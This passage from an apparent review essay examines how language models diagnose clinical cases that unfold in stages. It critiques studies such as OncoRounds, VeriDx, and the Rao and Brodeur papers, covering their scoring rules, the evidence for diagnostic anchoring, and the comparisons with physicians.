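The difference between the two tests does not show how much having to ask for information lowers a model's score, because the patients and conditions also differ. The on-request test gave the model the list of 19 possible diagnoses, which makes it easier, and the researchers kept only admissions whose records held enough evidence for a diagnosis. Still, a score of 88% on real records is far above the 45% to 55% of 2024. Schwethelm and colleagues did not repeat the experiments on the order and amount of information. A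 model that is right nine times in ten has less room for an 18-point swing than Llama 2 Chat had, but its score could still shift by a smaller amount.

### Accuracy from one step to the next

When the question stays the same, models usually do better as the case goes on. In *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis*, Dinc, Bardak and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 104 difficult cases. They based the cases on the morning rounds of the Clinical Problem Solvers, a group that publishes discussions of real patients, and rewrote them so that models would be less likely to recognize them. The first stage gave the complaint, history, vital signs and physical examination. The second added basic blood tests and first imaging, and the third specialized tests and advanced imaging.

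Claude 3 Opus did best at the first stage, naming the right main diagnosis in 42.2% of cases, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best at the second and third, with 55.9% and 83.3%. Individual models also improved at each stage. Claude 3 Opus, for example, rose to 54.5% and then 78.4%. The researchers graded every stage against the same final diagnosis and gave credit for a closely related one, so the rise reflects how much the added findings helped the models.

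The size of the last increase is less certain. Dinc and colleagues write in their methods that the third stage left out definitive tests, but their results list biopsies among the information added at that stage, and a biopsy can come close to giving the diagnosis. They also gave the models each stage as a separate version of the case. The increase therefore shows that models can use more evidence, but not how they treat new evidence that contradicts an answer they have already given.

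Wang, Yang and Guo (2026), in *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, kept the model's earlier answer in the conversation. They took 56 published Chinese cases, half of them chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a common lung disease, and half relapsing polychondritis, a rare autoimmune disease that attacks cartilage and can affect several organs. Each model read the history and listed three possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. It then received the test results and gave a final diagnosis. The models were current in early 2025. The table shows how many of the 28 cases of each disease they got right, counting only the top diagnosis on the first list:

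| Model | COPD, first list | COPD, final | Polychondritis, first list | Polychondritis, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25 | 26 | 9 | 20 |
| Doubao 1.5 | 23 | 25 | 10 | 22 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 25 | 26 | 3 | 7 |
| Leftdoctor GPT 3.5 | 25 | 23 | 2 | 8 |

The models recognized COPD from the history, so the test results added little. With polychondritis, the rare disease, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao 1.5 more than doubled their scores even though their wrong first lists were still in the conversation. Wang and colleagues sorted the 61 polychondritis errors by type, and in the largest group, 21 errors, models ignored evidence against their diagnosis, such as a negative laboratory result. Two diseases are too few to say how common and rare diseases differ in general. The only decline was Leftdoctor GPT's loss of two COPD cases, which could easily be chance. In *ASCENT*, o3-mini also agreed more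 closely with the physicians' impressions at later steps.

Scores that fall from turn to turn tend to come from tests that ask a new question at each turn. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses real threads in which a patient asks a medical question and then writes back with follow-ups. Another model grades each reply from 0 to 100. GPT-5's average dropped from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on the first follow-up, and GPT-4o's from 58.2 to 50.2. Claude Haiku started at 72.3 and had lost 25 points by the second follow-up. The follow-up questions may be harder, because patients often write back when the first answer did not settle the matter. To show that the conversation itself lowered the scores, a tester would have to give the same follow-up to a fresh model with a summary of the earlier turns.

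### A falling score and a changing question

*OncoRounds* is the most detailed test in which scores fall as the case goes on. For *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues wrote 20 complex blood-cancer cases, many of them relapses after a transplant or several earlier treatments. Each case has three rounds: a visit to an outpatient clinic, the first week on a ward, and long-term treatment planning once the genetic results are in. In every round, the model requests one piece of information at a time until it commits to a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan. The team tested 32 models released between December 2024 and February 2026.

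The average score fell from 58.0% in the first round to 55.1% in the second and 51.2% in the third. Of the 32 models, 25 scored lower in the third round than in the first. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score, 68.1%.

The reference answer changes from round to round, however. In the first round it is often a broad label. By the third it can include the genetic subtype, the risk group and the treatment history, and a model that leaves out an essential part gets half a point. These four cases show how much the change in the reference answer matters (the counts are numbers of models):

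| Reference diagnosis, first round | Reference diagnosis, third round | Right in first round | Of those, right in third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected chronic leukemia that has turned into an aggressive lymphoma | The same, with the type and stage of the lymphoma | 30 | 30 |
| T-cell acute lymphoblastic leukemia after first treatment | An early-precursor subtype of it, with molecular signs of treatment failure | 30 | 18 |
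| Acute leukemia | Relapsed acute myeloid leukemia with myelodysplasia-related changes, after a stem cell transplant | 22 | 10 |
| Myelodysplastic syndrome (a bone marrow disease that can become leukemia) | Relapsed or refractory acute myeloid leukemia with myelodysplasia-related changes, several chromosome abnormalities and adverse risk | 29 | 3 |

In the last of these cases, models correctly moved from myelodysplastic syndrome to acute myeloid leukemia when the new results came in, but lost credit because they did not give the full classification. Braitsch and colleagues say the falling scores do not mean that additional data harms performance, but argue that the missing detail matters because treatment for these cancers depends on the subtype. Still, a model that moves from the right family of disease to a more specific, though incomplete, diagnosis has made progress, and here its score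 goes down.

Diagnosis grades hardly declined. The share of fully right diagnoses fell from 48.7% to 44.6% to 41.6%, but the share of wrong ones also fell, from 17.0% to 6.7%, before rising to 11.6%. With half a point for each partly right diagnosis, as in the study's scoring, the average comes to 65.9%, 69.0% and 65.0%. The overall score averages the marks for diagnosis, alternative diagnoses and treatment. If Braitsch and colleagues calculated it the same way within each round, nearly all of its 6.8-point fall came from the alternative diagnoses and treatment plans. They note that these two parts are more subjective to grade.

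The models also requested little information in the third round, making fewer than two requests on average. Their information coverage, the share of the available facts that a model obtained, fell from about 57% in each of the first two rounds to 26% in the third. Scores were lowest in the third round, but the models had not seen most of the new information, so an overload of new results probably did not cause the low scores.

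Grading may also have distorted the scores. Five copies of GPT-5 Mini graded every answer by majority vote. Their grades agreed well with a hematologist's but were somewhat stricter. GPT-5 Mini was also one of the 32 models tested. It ranked tenth overall but had the highest average in the first two rounds and the highest treatment score. This may be a coincidence, or the grading may have favored answers written in GPT-5 Mini's style. A grade of partly right could also depend on wording. In one case, GPT-4.1 identified the relapsed leukemia and its subtype but got half credit, partly because it mentioned sepsis. The reference diagnosis leaves out sepsis, although the case's title mentions septic shock.

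### Do early mistakes persist?

Braitsch and colleagues also followed each diagnosis from the first round to the third. They had 630 complete pairs of a model and a case, and counted a partly right diagnosis as not right:

| First-round diagnosis | Right in the third round | Not right in the third round |
|---|---|---|
| Right (307) | 151 (49.2%) | 156 (50.8%) |
| Wrong or partly right (323) | 111 (34.4%) | 212 (65.6%) |

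The paper describes this as "pronounced diagnostic anchoring" and reports that incorrect diagnoses persisted at "nearly twice the rate" of correct ones. Its counts show a rate only about a third higher. Of the first diagnoses that were wrong or partly right, 65.6% never became right, while 49.2% of the right ones stayed right. "Nearly twice" may come from a different ratio in the table, which compares the 212 wrong or partly right diagnoses that never became right with the 111 that did, a ratio of 1.9.

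Other explanations further weaken the evidence for anchoring. Overall, 41.6% of third-round diagnoses were right. If the first diagnosis had no connection with the last, both rows of the table would show that figure, instead of 49.2% and 34.4%. The 15-point gap is real, but it could arise without models clinging to an earlier answer. A model that knows little about blood cancer will tend to be wrong in both rounds, and so will most models on a hard case.

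Most of the right diagnoses that the graders later marked down became partly right, and 70 of the 156 came from three of the 20 cases. The first-round reference answers also cause the opposite problem, in which a model's early diagnosis is scored too low. In one case, the reference diagnosis only describes the patient's swollen lymph nodes, enlarged liver and spleen, and skin lesions, and just one model matched it. A model that named a specific disease there could lose credit for being too definite too early, and the study would then count it as having an early error to recover from.

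Braitsch and colleagues also looked for anchoring in the models' written reasoning. They had Claude Opus 4.6 read 1,008 reasoning traces from 17 models and label any errors from a list. It found errors in 89 traces (8.8%), most commonly stopping the search too early, premature closure and anchoring. The study's abstract calls these the dominant failure modes, but the models were wrong far more than 8.8% of the time. Either most wrong answers have other causes, such as missing information, or their causes do not show up in the written reasoning.

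Models differed widely in how often they recovered from a wrong first diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.5 finished with the right diagnosis in all six such cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in seven of eight. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, did so in none of nine, and Qwen3 Next 80B in one of 14. The exact rates are unreliable with so few cases per model, but a gap as wide as seven of eight against none of nine is unlikely to be due to chance. This suggests that only some models have trouble recovering.

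### The same information, in steps or all at once

In the cleanest comparison of this kind, by Fang and colleagues, a small model from 2025 did equally well whether it got an exam case in pieces or in one prompt, provided the question came last. The large losses come from tests where the model must request information, such as those by Mohamed and colleagues and by Ravenda and colleagues, who call the drop a "gathering loss". In these tests, the model ends up with fewer facts than one that reads the whole file, so we can learn little from them about the effect of receiving the same facts in steps.

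A different approach is to let the model work through a case in steps, correct its early steps, and see whether the end improves. Cao and Chen (2026), in *VeriDx*, did this with 188 difficult respiratory cases from real hospital records, which run to 20,000 to 30,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one). Each case unfolds as follows:

1. The model reads the initial presentation and writes a differential diagnosis and a list of tests.
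2. A program gives it the results of the tests it listed, and no others. The model updates its differential and orders further tests.
3. The program then gives it the later evidence, such as pathology, but only the parts that bear on its current list of diagnoses and tests. The model gives a final diagnosis, its reasons and a treatment plan.

In one run the model relied on its own steps throughout. In another, Cao and Chen replaced its first differential and test list with those of specialists, and in a third they replaced both the first and the second set. These are the accuracy scores for some of the models, working from text alone:

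| Model | Its own steps | Specialists' first step | Specialists' first and second steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.82 |

Cao and Chen conclude that many diagnostic errors go back to commitments a model broke earlier in its reasoning. The table supports part of this, since better early steps lead to better final answers, which means early errors cause later ones in this test. But correcting the first step raised each model's score by only 0.05 to 0.07. Even with a specialist's opening list and the results of the specialist's tests, GPT-5.5 still got most cases wrong by this measure. Almost all of the gain came with the second correction.

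The second correction removes the model's mistakes and gives it a specialist's differential from a point when the first results were already in, which for many patients probably includes the final diagnosis. It also gives the model more evidence, because the program releases later findings according to the current list of diagnoses and tests. A model that never suspected a fungal infection might not receive the culture that proves one. The rise from 0.36 to 0.88 could therefore come from clearer reasoning, from the strong hint in the specialist's differential, or from the additional evidence. To separate these effects, a tester could release all the evidence in every run and change only the differential that the model sees.

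It is also unclear how much worse the models do when they take these cases in steps. Cao and Chen write that most models do well when they get all the information upfront and substantially worse when it arrives in stages. The table they cite has no scores for complete information, only for the three stepwise conditions above. The closest substitute is the last column, where scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.89 across all models and settings. But in that column the model has the specialists' lists as well as the evidence, so it probably does better than it would with the evidence alone.

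These scores should be read with care. Qwen2.5-14B, a small model from 2024, beats GPT-5.5 by 0.26 in accuracy when both use their own steps, and within the Qwen2.5 family the smallest model scores best and the largest worst. The paper does not define accuracy for this table, but recall, the share of the reference answer that a model named, is nearly equal, at 0.62 for the small Qwen and 0.64 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 seems to have scored lower because it named additional diagnoses that were not in the reference answer. Cao and Chen report that models often expanded their differential too much and failed to narrow it when new evidence came in. In *ASCENT*, GPT-5.2 lost points in much the same way. This is partly a real fault, since a list that never gets shorter is not much help by the third day, but it is different from forgetting or misreading the new information.

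### Checking each diagnosis against its obligations

Cao and Chen built *VeriDx* to catch such errors while the case is still open. Their idea is that a model that names a disease should then make the checks that disease calls for. If it suggests a pulmonary embolism for the invented woman with the swollen calf, it should look for a clot on imaging, judge how dangerous the clot would be, and consider what else could make her breathless. They drew up a profile for each respiratory disease from 2,563 guidelines and reference documents, and physicians reviewed the profiles. Each profile lists the disease's typical picture, findings for and against it, diseases that look like it, the critical tests, and the conditions for closing the case.

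After each of the first two stages, the program matches every diagnosis on the model's list to its profile and marks each obligation as satisfied, unresolved or violated. Missing information counts as unresolved, never as a negative finding. The program can then strike out a diagnosis if there is explicit evidence against it, add a missing lookalike disease or test, and delay the final diagnosis while important obligations are unresolved. The model continues from the corrected version, so the checks affect what evidence it receives next.

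Cao and Chen scored the results on six dimensions with a model as grader. These are GPT-5.5's scores on the three that bear most on an unfolding case, in a setting where it also saw the images:

| Condition | Revising the differential | Choosing tests | Final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Checks on the differential only | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Checks on the tests only | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
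| Both | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 improved by similar amounts. The gain in choosing tests is partly built in, because the program adds the tests that guidelines call for and the grader then looks for the required tests. The final diagnosis score is a better measure of whether the checks help. It rose by 0.11 with both kinds of check, but by only 0.03 to 0.04 with either one alone. That fits the design of the evaluation, in which better lists of diagnoses and better lists of tests each bring in more evidence.

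When Cao and Chen switched off the rule about when to close a case, GPT-5.5's score for revising the differential fell from 0.68 to 0.50, and its final diagnosis score fell from 0.71 to 0.65. Settling too early therefore seems to explain some of the lost performance in the middle of a case, but not most of the gap to a perfect score. The model's final diagnosis score of 0.60 without checks looks far better than its 0.31 accuracy in the substitution experiment with images, but the grader here gave separate marks for naming the right disease, being specific and covering all parts of the diagnosis, so an incomplete answer could still earn a good score.

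### Conversation as a possible cause

If models do worse when the same facts arrive in steps, the conversation itself may be the reason. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied this outside medicine in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split complete instructions for tasks such as mathematics problems into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one turn at a time. The models did worse than when they received the complete instruction at once. When a request is incomplete, a model tends to fill the gaps with assumptions and answer anyway, and its later replies build on those assumptions.

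One of their conversations shows how this happens. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, received a calorie problem in six pieces. In its first reply it described four pastries that had nothing to do with the question. It understood the facts the user then supplied, but kept updating the details it had made up. By the end it had lost track of the original question, which asked for the total calories, and gave the figure for the mini blueberry muffins alone.

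The equivalent in a medical case would be a model that decides on Monday that the woman has a clot, and on Wednesday works out how to adjust the dose of a blood thinner she should no longer be taking. Braitsch and colleagues suggest that this effect contributed to the falling scores in *OncoRounds*, along with models' tendency to overlook text in the middle of a long context. *SeDT* (2026) links the two, arguing that models pay too little attention to the middle turns even when those contain critical requirements. By the last round of an *OncoRounds* case, the conversation can exceed 10,000 tokens, with the earlier results in the middle. Braitsch and colleagues did not test either explanation, and the stricter reference answers and the missing requests could produce the same decline.

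Later work found the drop in newer models too, but its tests changed more than how the information arrived. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), users revise their request or switch to another task partway through. DeepSeek V3.2 lost up to about 30% of its single-turn accuracy on one set of database tasks, and GPT 5.1 often reached its limit of 100 tool calls on programming tasks without finishing. A doctor faces something similar when a patient's symptoms change, but these users changed what they wanted, which is harder to handle than more facts about a fixed question.

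A second possible cause is that a model's searches find different documents when information arrives in pieces. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that models did worse on multi-step factual questions when the question was split up, and that a search system supplying documents did not remove the loss. The strongest search method had the largest absolute drop. Part of the problem was that the search found different documents for a split question, although the content was the same. A hospital model that searches a patient's record or a guideline after each new finding might have the same problem, since "breathless after a flight" and the full list of findings would probably bring up different pages.

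New turns can also lower performance without adding any evidence, as in the tests of resistance to suggestion in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*. An anxious patient or a confident colleague could cause this with a suggestion, regardless of the test results.

It is still uncertain how much any of this affects diagnosis, but the medical evidence is more encouraging than the general results. Fang and colleagues tested exam cases in a design similar to Laban and colleagues', and GPT-5-mini corrected most of its hasty early answers once it had the full case. However, the model already scored close to the maximum on these questions, which were multiple-choice, and the answer options may have helped it reach the right diagnosis.

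Wang and colleagues' polychondritis cases had no answer options, and DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao 1.5 still replaced many of their own wrong first diagnoses. Kimi K1.5 received the same test results but got only 7 of 28 cases right. Its first list of diagnoses may have biased its later answers, or it may not have known the disease well enough to recognize it however much evidence it received. Distinguishing these explanations requires comparing runs with and without a planted wrong earlier judgment, using the same evidence.

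## Are models weaker at the start of a case, when little is known?

Two studies published in April 2026 seem to contradict each other. In *JAMA Network Open*, Rao and colleagues reported that 21 models did worst on differential diagnosis, the task that opens a case, and usually failed at it. In *Science*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (first posted in 2024 as *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*) found that OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, beat physicians by the widest margin at triage, when a nurse has just met the patient and the staff know very little. Rao and colleagues also tested o1, so a difference between models cannot explain the contradiction. Most of it comes from how the two teams scored a list of possible diagnoses.

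### Twenty-nine teaching cases

Rao and colleagues used 29 cases from the *MSD Manual*, an online medical reference. Each case gives the history, examination and laboratory results in steps, with questions along the way. The questions cover five areas: conditions that could explain the findings, tests to order, the final diagnosis, management of the patient, and a mixed group of other topics. A question can have several correct options, and the reader must select all of them. The models answered in their own words, and medical students matched each answer to the options. Rao and colleagues ran every case three times and collected 16,254 answers. Each run had 258 questions, or about nine per case.

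The models' overall accuracy ranged from 0.81 to 0.90. Rao and colleagues also calculated a failure rate, the share of questions that a model did not answer fully correctly. It was lowest for final diagnosis and highest for differential diagnosis, where it often exceeded 0.80. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, states in its press release *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* that every model failed to produce "an appropriate differential diagnosis" more than 80% of the time. The result does not support that wording, because a model fails a question if it leaves out a single condition, and a list with one omission can still be appropriate.

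### How a mostly right list becomes a failure

Under the all-or-nothing rule, a model passes only if its answer includes every correct option and no incorrect one, so errors compound across options as they do across the steps of a case. Suppose a differential question has ten options, and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time. If its errors are independent, it would fail about 80% of such questions, compared with 15% with only one option.

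These figures are illustrative, and a model's errors within one question are probably related, which would make the drop smaller. Still, a model can fail 80% of questions while getting most of the list right.

The study's own accuracy figures are consistent with this. Rao and colleagues ran a regression on accuracy that allowed for some questions being harder than others. Compared with the baseline question type, accuracy was 0.08 lower for differential diagnosis, 0.13 higher for final diagnosis, 0.05 higher for management and 0.08 higher for the mixed group. They do not name the baseline, but it must be diagnostic testing, the only type without a figure of its own. Accuracy was therefore about 0.21 lower for differential diagnosis than for final diagnosis.

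The gap is real but much smaller than the failure rates suggest. It also shows that the accuracy figures must include partial credit. If a model got no credit for a nearly complete list, a failure rate of 0.80 would mean an accuracy of 0.20 on differential diagnosis. The regression would then put its accuracy on final diagnosis at about 0.41, and no model could have reached an overall accuracy of 0.81. Rao and colleagues do not explain how the students awarded partial credit, so it is hard to know exactly what an accuracy of, say, 0.75 on these questions means.

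### Too short or too long?

Rao and colleagues conclude that clinicians preserve uncertainty, whereas models "collapse prematurely onto single answers". Their failure rate cannot show this, because a list of diagnoses fails whether it is too short or too long. A model that answered only "pneumonia" would fail, and so would one that named every correct condition plus one more.

In other tests, models list too many diagnoses or too few. GPT-5.2 in *ASCENT* and GPT-5.5 in *VeriDx* lost points largely by suggesting conditions that were not in the reference answer. In *MentalBench* (2026), which is based on the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, models choose one or more diagnoses from a set of options. Models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families scored on average 39.6 points lower in ambiguous cases, where they often dropped alternatives that were still plausible. Open-weight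 models (those anyone can download) more often kept wrong options in cases that were not ambiguous. Whether a model's list is too long or too short therefore seems to depend on the model and on whether it writes the list itself or picks from one. All 32 models in *OncoRounds* also did worst on differential reasoning, averaging 43.6% against 66.6% for diagnosis.

The difference between question types is also weak evidence of how models do at the start of a case. A differential question comes early and asks for several conditions, whereas a final diagnosis question comes late and usually asks for one, so either the lack of information or the longer answer could make the early question harder. Dinc and colleagues separated the two by asking for the same thing at every stage. The best score roughly doubled between the first stage and the last, so a lack of information does make a large difference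 on its own.

The study also does not show that doctors would have done better, because Rao and colleagues did not test any clinicians and state that the study was not designed for such a comparison. Two experienced physicians writing lists for the same patient would often disagree about the fourth or fifth entry, so they might fail many of these questions too.

Rao and colleagues turned off web search and any optional reasoning setting, which makes a model work through a problem at length before answering. A hospital would probably use both, so the scores may understate what the models could do. The cases are public, though, so some models may have trained on them, which could raise their scores. One student graded each answer, although different students usually graded the three repeats. The newest models tested, such as Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, date from late 2025.

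### The PrIME-LLM score

Rao and colleagues combine a model's accuracy on the five question types into one number, the PrIME-LLM score. They plot the five accuracies on a radar chart, whose axes spread from a center at equal angles, and join the points to form a pentagon. The score is the area of this pentagon divided by the area of a perfect model's pentagon. They prefer this to a simple average because they want to reward balanced competence.

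The formula follows from the geometry. Two neighboring accuracies a and b form a triangle with the center of the chart, and its area is ½ × a × b × sin 72°. The pentagon consists of five such triangles. Dividing by the perfect pentagon, in which every accuracy is 1, cancels the ½ and the sine:

PrIME-LLM = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

The score is the average of the products of neighboring accuracies. A model with 0.88 on every axis gets 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.77, so a score of 0.77 does not mean that the model gets 77% of answers right. These invented profiles show what the formula does with uneven performance:

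| Accuracy on the five axes, in order | Average | PrIME-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 1, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

The most balanced model scores slightly lower than one that is perfect at two tasks and poor at three. Moving the two perfect scores apart on the chart lowers the second model's score to 0.45, although its accuracies are the same. The score depends on which tasks are next to each other on the chart, and that order is arbitrary.

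With realistic profiles, the score hardly depends on how accuracy varies across the question types. If accuracy on diagnostic testing is 0.82 and the regression figures are used for the other types, the five axes are 0.74 for differential diagnosis, 0.82 for testing, 0.95 for final diagnosis, 0.87 for management and 0.90 for the mixed group. The formula gives 0.732, and squaring the average of the five gives 0.733. So a weakness in differential diagnosis of the size Rao and colleagues measured lowers the score almost entirely by lowering the average.

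Squaring also explains why the new score seems to separate the models better. Overall accuracy ranged from 0.81 to 0.90 and PrIME-LLM scores from 0.64 to 0.78, but squaring the accuracies alone gives a wider range, from 0.66 to 0.81. Rao and colleagues take the wider spread of PrIME-LLM scores as a sign that accuracy hides important differences, but squaring increases the random variation between runs as well as the differences between models. The two measures ranked the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

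Grok 4 and GPT-5 scored highest, at 0.78, though many of the differences among the top six models were not statistically significant. Rao and colleagues are inconsistent about which model scored lowest. In the abstract they name Gemini 1.5 Flash, as does the Mass General Brigham release, which gives its score as 0.64. In the results section they name Claude 3.5 Haiku, but a few lines later they use Gemini 1.5 Flash, also at 0.64, as their example of a weak model. They also describe Haiku there as comparable to the early Gemini models, so the order of the lowest-scoring models may not mean much.

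In the study, newer models generally beat older ones from the same developer. The eleven models built for reasoning averaged 0.76, against 0.67 for the other ten. The square roots of these scores give accuracies of roughly 0.87 and 0.82.

### Real patients at triage

Brodeur and colleagues ran several experiments, most of them on written cases. Their emergency department experiment used the records of real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They drew 80 cases at random from a two-week period, all of patients whom the hospital then admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care, and could not retrieve the data for one. For each patient they took information from three points in the visit:

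1. At triage, they took what the nurse had recorded: age, sex, complaint, vital signs, how the patient arrived, an urgency rating, a note and a presumptive diagnosis.
2. After the emergency doctor's evaluation, they took the history, the physical examination, the laboratory and imaging results, and the doctor's written reasoning.
3. At admission, they took the admitting team's history, examination, assessment and plan.

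At each point, o1, the older GPT-4o and two attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) in internal medicine each wrote a list of possible diagnoses from the same text. Two other attending physicians determined the true diagnosis from the whole record, including follow-up visits, and then graded the lists on the Bond scale, which runs from 0 (nothing close to the true diagnosis) to 5 (the exact diagnosis). A list succeeded if it scored 4 or 5, and the diagnosis could appear anywhere in the first five entries.

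The graders did not know who had written each list. Models and doctors format their answers differently, so Brodeur and colleagues used software to pull out the diagnoses, spell out the abbreviations and cut every list to five entries. When asked to guess whether a list came from a person or a model, each grader answered "can't tell" about 84% of the time. These are the success rates in the 2024 version, with 79 patients:

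| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| After the emergency doctor's evaluation | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The version in *Science* has 76 patients and slightly different percentages. At triage, o1 was right or nearly right for 51 patients (67.1%), against 42 (55.3%) and 38 (50.0%) for the two physicians, according to epocrates' summary for clinicians, *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). At admission, o1 was right or nearly right for 62 patients (81.6%), and the physicians for 60 (78.9%) and 53 (69.7%).

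The two physicians and o1 all did worse at the start of the case, and the drop was larger for the physicians. Between triage and admission, the physicians gained about 24 and 20 percentage points, and o1 gained about 14. With 76 patients, each percentage has a margin of error of around 10 points. By admission, o1 was only two patients ahead of the better physician, who was seven ahead of the other.

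The gains also overstate how much the evidence helped. The admission notes include the admitting team's assessment, which often names the diagnosis or comes close to it. By then, o1 and the two physicians were partly reading another doctor's conclusion, which may be one reason their scores moved closer together. Even the triage data contained the nurse's presumptive diagnosis. The comparison is still fair because the model and the physicians had the same text, but the admission scores do not measure unaided reasoning.

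### What the comparison with physicians leaves open

News reports described the result as a model beating emergency doctors. In *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, Kristen Panthagani, who is training in emergency medicine, points out that the two physicians compared with the model were internists. Internists usually take over at admission, the stage at which the model had little or no advantage. Emergency doctors have far more practice at listing possible diagnoses from a triage note, and the experiment did not measure how well they would have done.

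Panthagani also objects to the task. An emergency doctor who sees a patient with chest pain first wants to know whether the patient has something that could kill them. With only five places on the list, the doctor may include a rare, deadly condition and leave out heartburn. If the patient turns out to have heartburn, the list counts as a failure on the Bond scale, even though the doctor did the job properly. She would rather compare how often models and doctors miss deadly conditions.

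Brodeur and colleagues ran a similar experiment on teaching cases with o1-preview, an earlier version of o1. They gave the model only the triage information from 18 cases for which physicians had previously listed the diagnoses a doctor must not miss. The model listed 92% of these diagnoses in the median case, but 62% or fewer in a quarter of the cases. It did not do significantly better than GPT-4, attending physicians or residents. So there is no good evidence that the model had an advantage on the measure closest to the purpose of triage, though a sample of 18 cases could only have revealed a large one.

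List length may also have given the model an advantage. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a newsletter essay also submitted to *Science* as a letter, argues that the study's scoring rewards answers that name many things. On 101 published journal cases, o1-preview put the right diagnosis first 66.3% of the time and in its first ten 81.2% of the time, so the later entries added about 15 percentage points. The emergency experiment's limit of five diagnoses reduced this effect but did not remove it, because a physician who listed two would have had fewer chances of a match than a model that listed five. The essay describes o1's 67.1% at triage as the share of cases with the right diagnosis at the top of the list, but the graders gave credit for a match in any of the five places.

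Other experts questioned how far the result carries over to practice. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield notes that the patients came from one elite hospital and that Brodeur and colleagues did not analyze where the model fails. Its errors could be concentrated among older patients or those who don't speak English. The sample also contains only admitted patients, whereas a triage nurse sees many people who go home the same day.

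In an interview with Narang (2026), *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, takes the result to mean that the diagnostic performance of models is "not just an artifact of the evaluation mechanisms like vignettes". He adds that models are very good at putting together information that a physician has already collected. At triage, a nurse had collected the information, and nobody asked o1 to question the patient or to notice that she looked unwell.

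### One list, several scores

The 61-year-old woman with breathlessness shows how the two studies can both be right. Suppose that on Monday a model lists pneumonia, pulmonary embolism, a collapsed lung, heart failure and a strained muscle. Experts writing a teaching case might have chosen pneumonia, pulmonary embolism, a collapsed lung and pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart). Her final diagnosis is pneumonia. The same list then earns these scores:

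| Scoring rule | Compared with | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing, as in Rao and colleagues' failure rate | The experts' four conditions | 0 |
| F1, as in *ASCENT* | The experts' four conditions | 0.67 |
| Right diagnosis among the first five, as in Brodeur and colleagues' study | Pneumonia | Full marks |
| Exact match | Pneumonia | 0 |
| F1 | Pneumonia | 0.33 |

A model that produced lists like this one for every patient could fail nearly all of Rao and colleagues' differential questions and still beat the Boston physicians. Conversely, a model that reproduced the experts' list perfectly would fail under Brodeur and colleagues' rule if the patient had a disease the experts left out.

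None of these rules measures exactly what a doctor needs on Monday. Leaving out the embolism could kill the woman, while adding a strained muscle would do almost no harm, but the all-or-nothing rule penalizes both equally. Brodeur and colleagues' rule ignores the embolism if she turns out not to have one, even though failing to consider it on Monday would have been a serious mistake. A better rule would weight each condition by the harm of missing it and the burden of looking for it, roughly as the list of must-not-miss diagnoses does.

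In these two studies, models from 2024 and 2025 could often name the right disease from very little information, at least as often as two internists reading the same notes. They were much less reliable at writing the complete list of possible diagnoses that experts consider right at that point in the case. Without clinicians' scores on the same questions, we can't tell whether the models are weak at this or the task is hard. Model settings may also have contributed to the difference, since Brodeur and colleagues ran their model with high reasoning effort, according to the newsletter essay, and Rao and colleagues left such settings off. Both studies found lower accuracy early in a case than late, and the one that also tested physicians found the same pattern in them, so the early weakness is not specific to models.

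### Newer models and 154,834 emergency visits

*EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on a much larger set of real patients. It used 154,834 emergency visits that ended in admission, taken from MIMIC-IV, the hospital database that Hager and colleagues also used. The model sees everything dated up to admission and writes a list of diagnoses. Admission comes late in the emergency visit, which had a median length of 4.6 hours, but early in the hospital stay. Evidence is often still limited at that point, and only 16% of the records contain laboratory results dated before admission.

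The reference answer is the set of diagnoses the hospital billed for the emergency visit, about 1.6 per patient. Some depend on facts that nobody knew at admission, such as a culture result from two days later. Li and colleagues therefore had another model check each diagnosis against the record, and scored the models mainly on the 32.7% that specific findings in the record supported. Four clinicians rechecked this sorting, and the models ranked the same under a stricter version based on their judgments.

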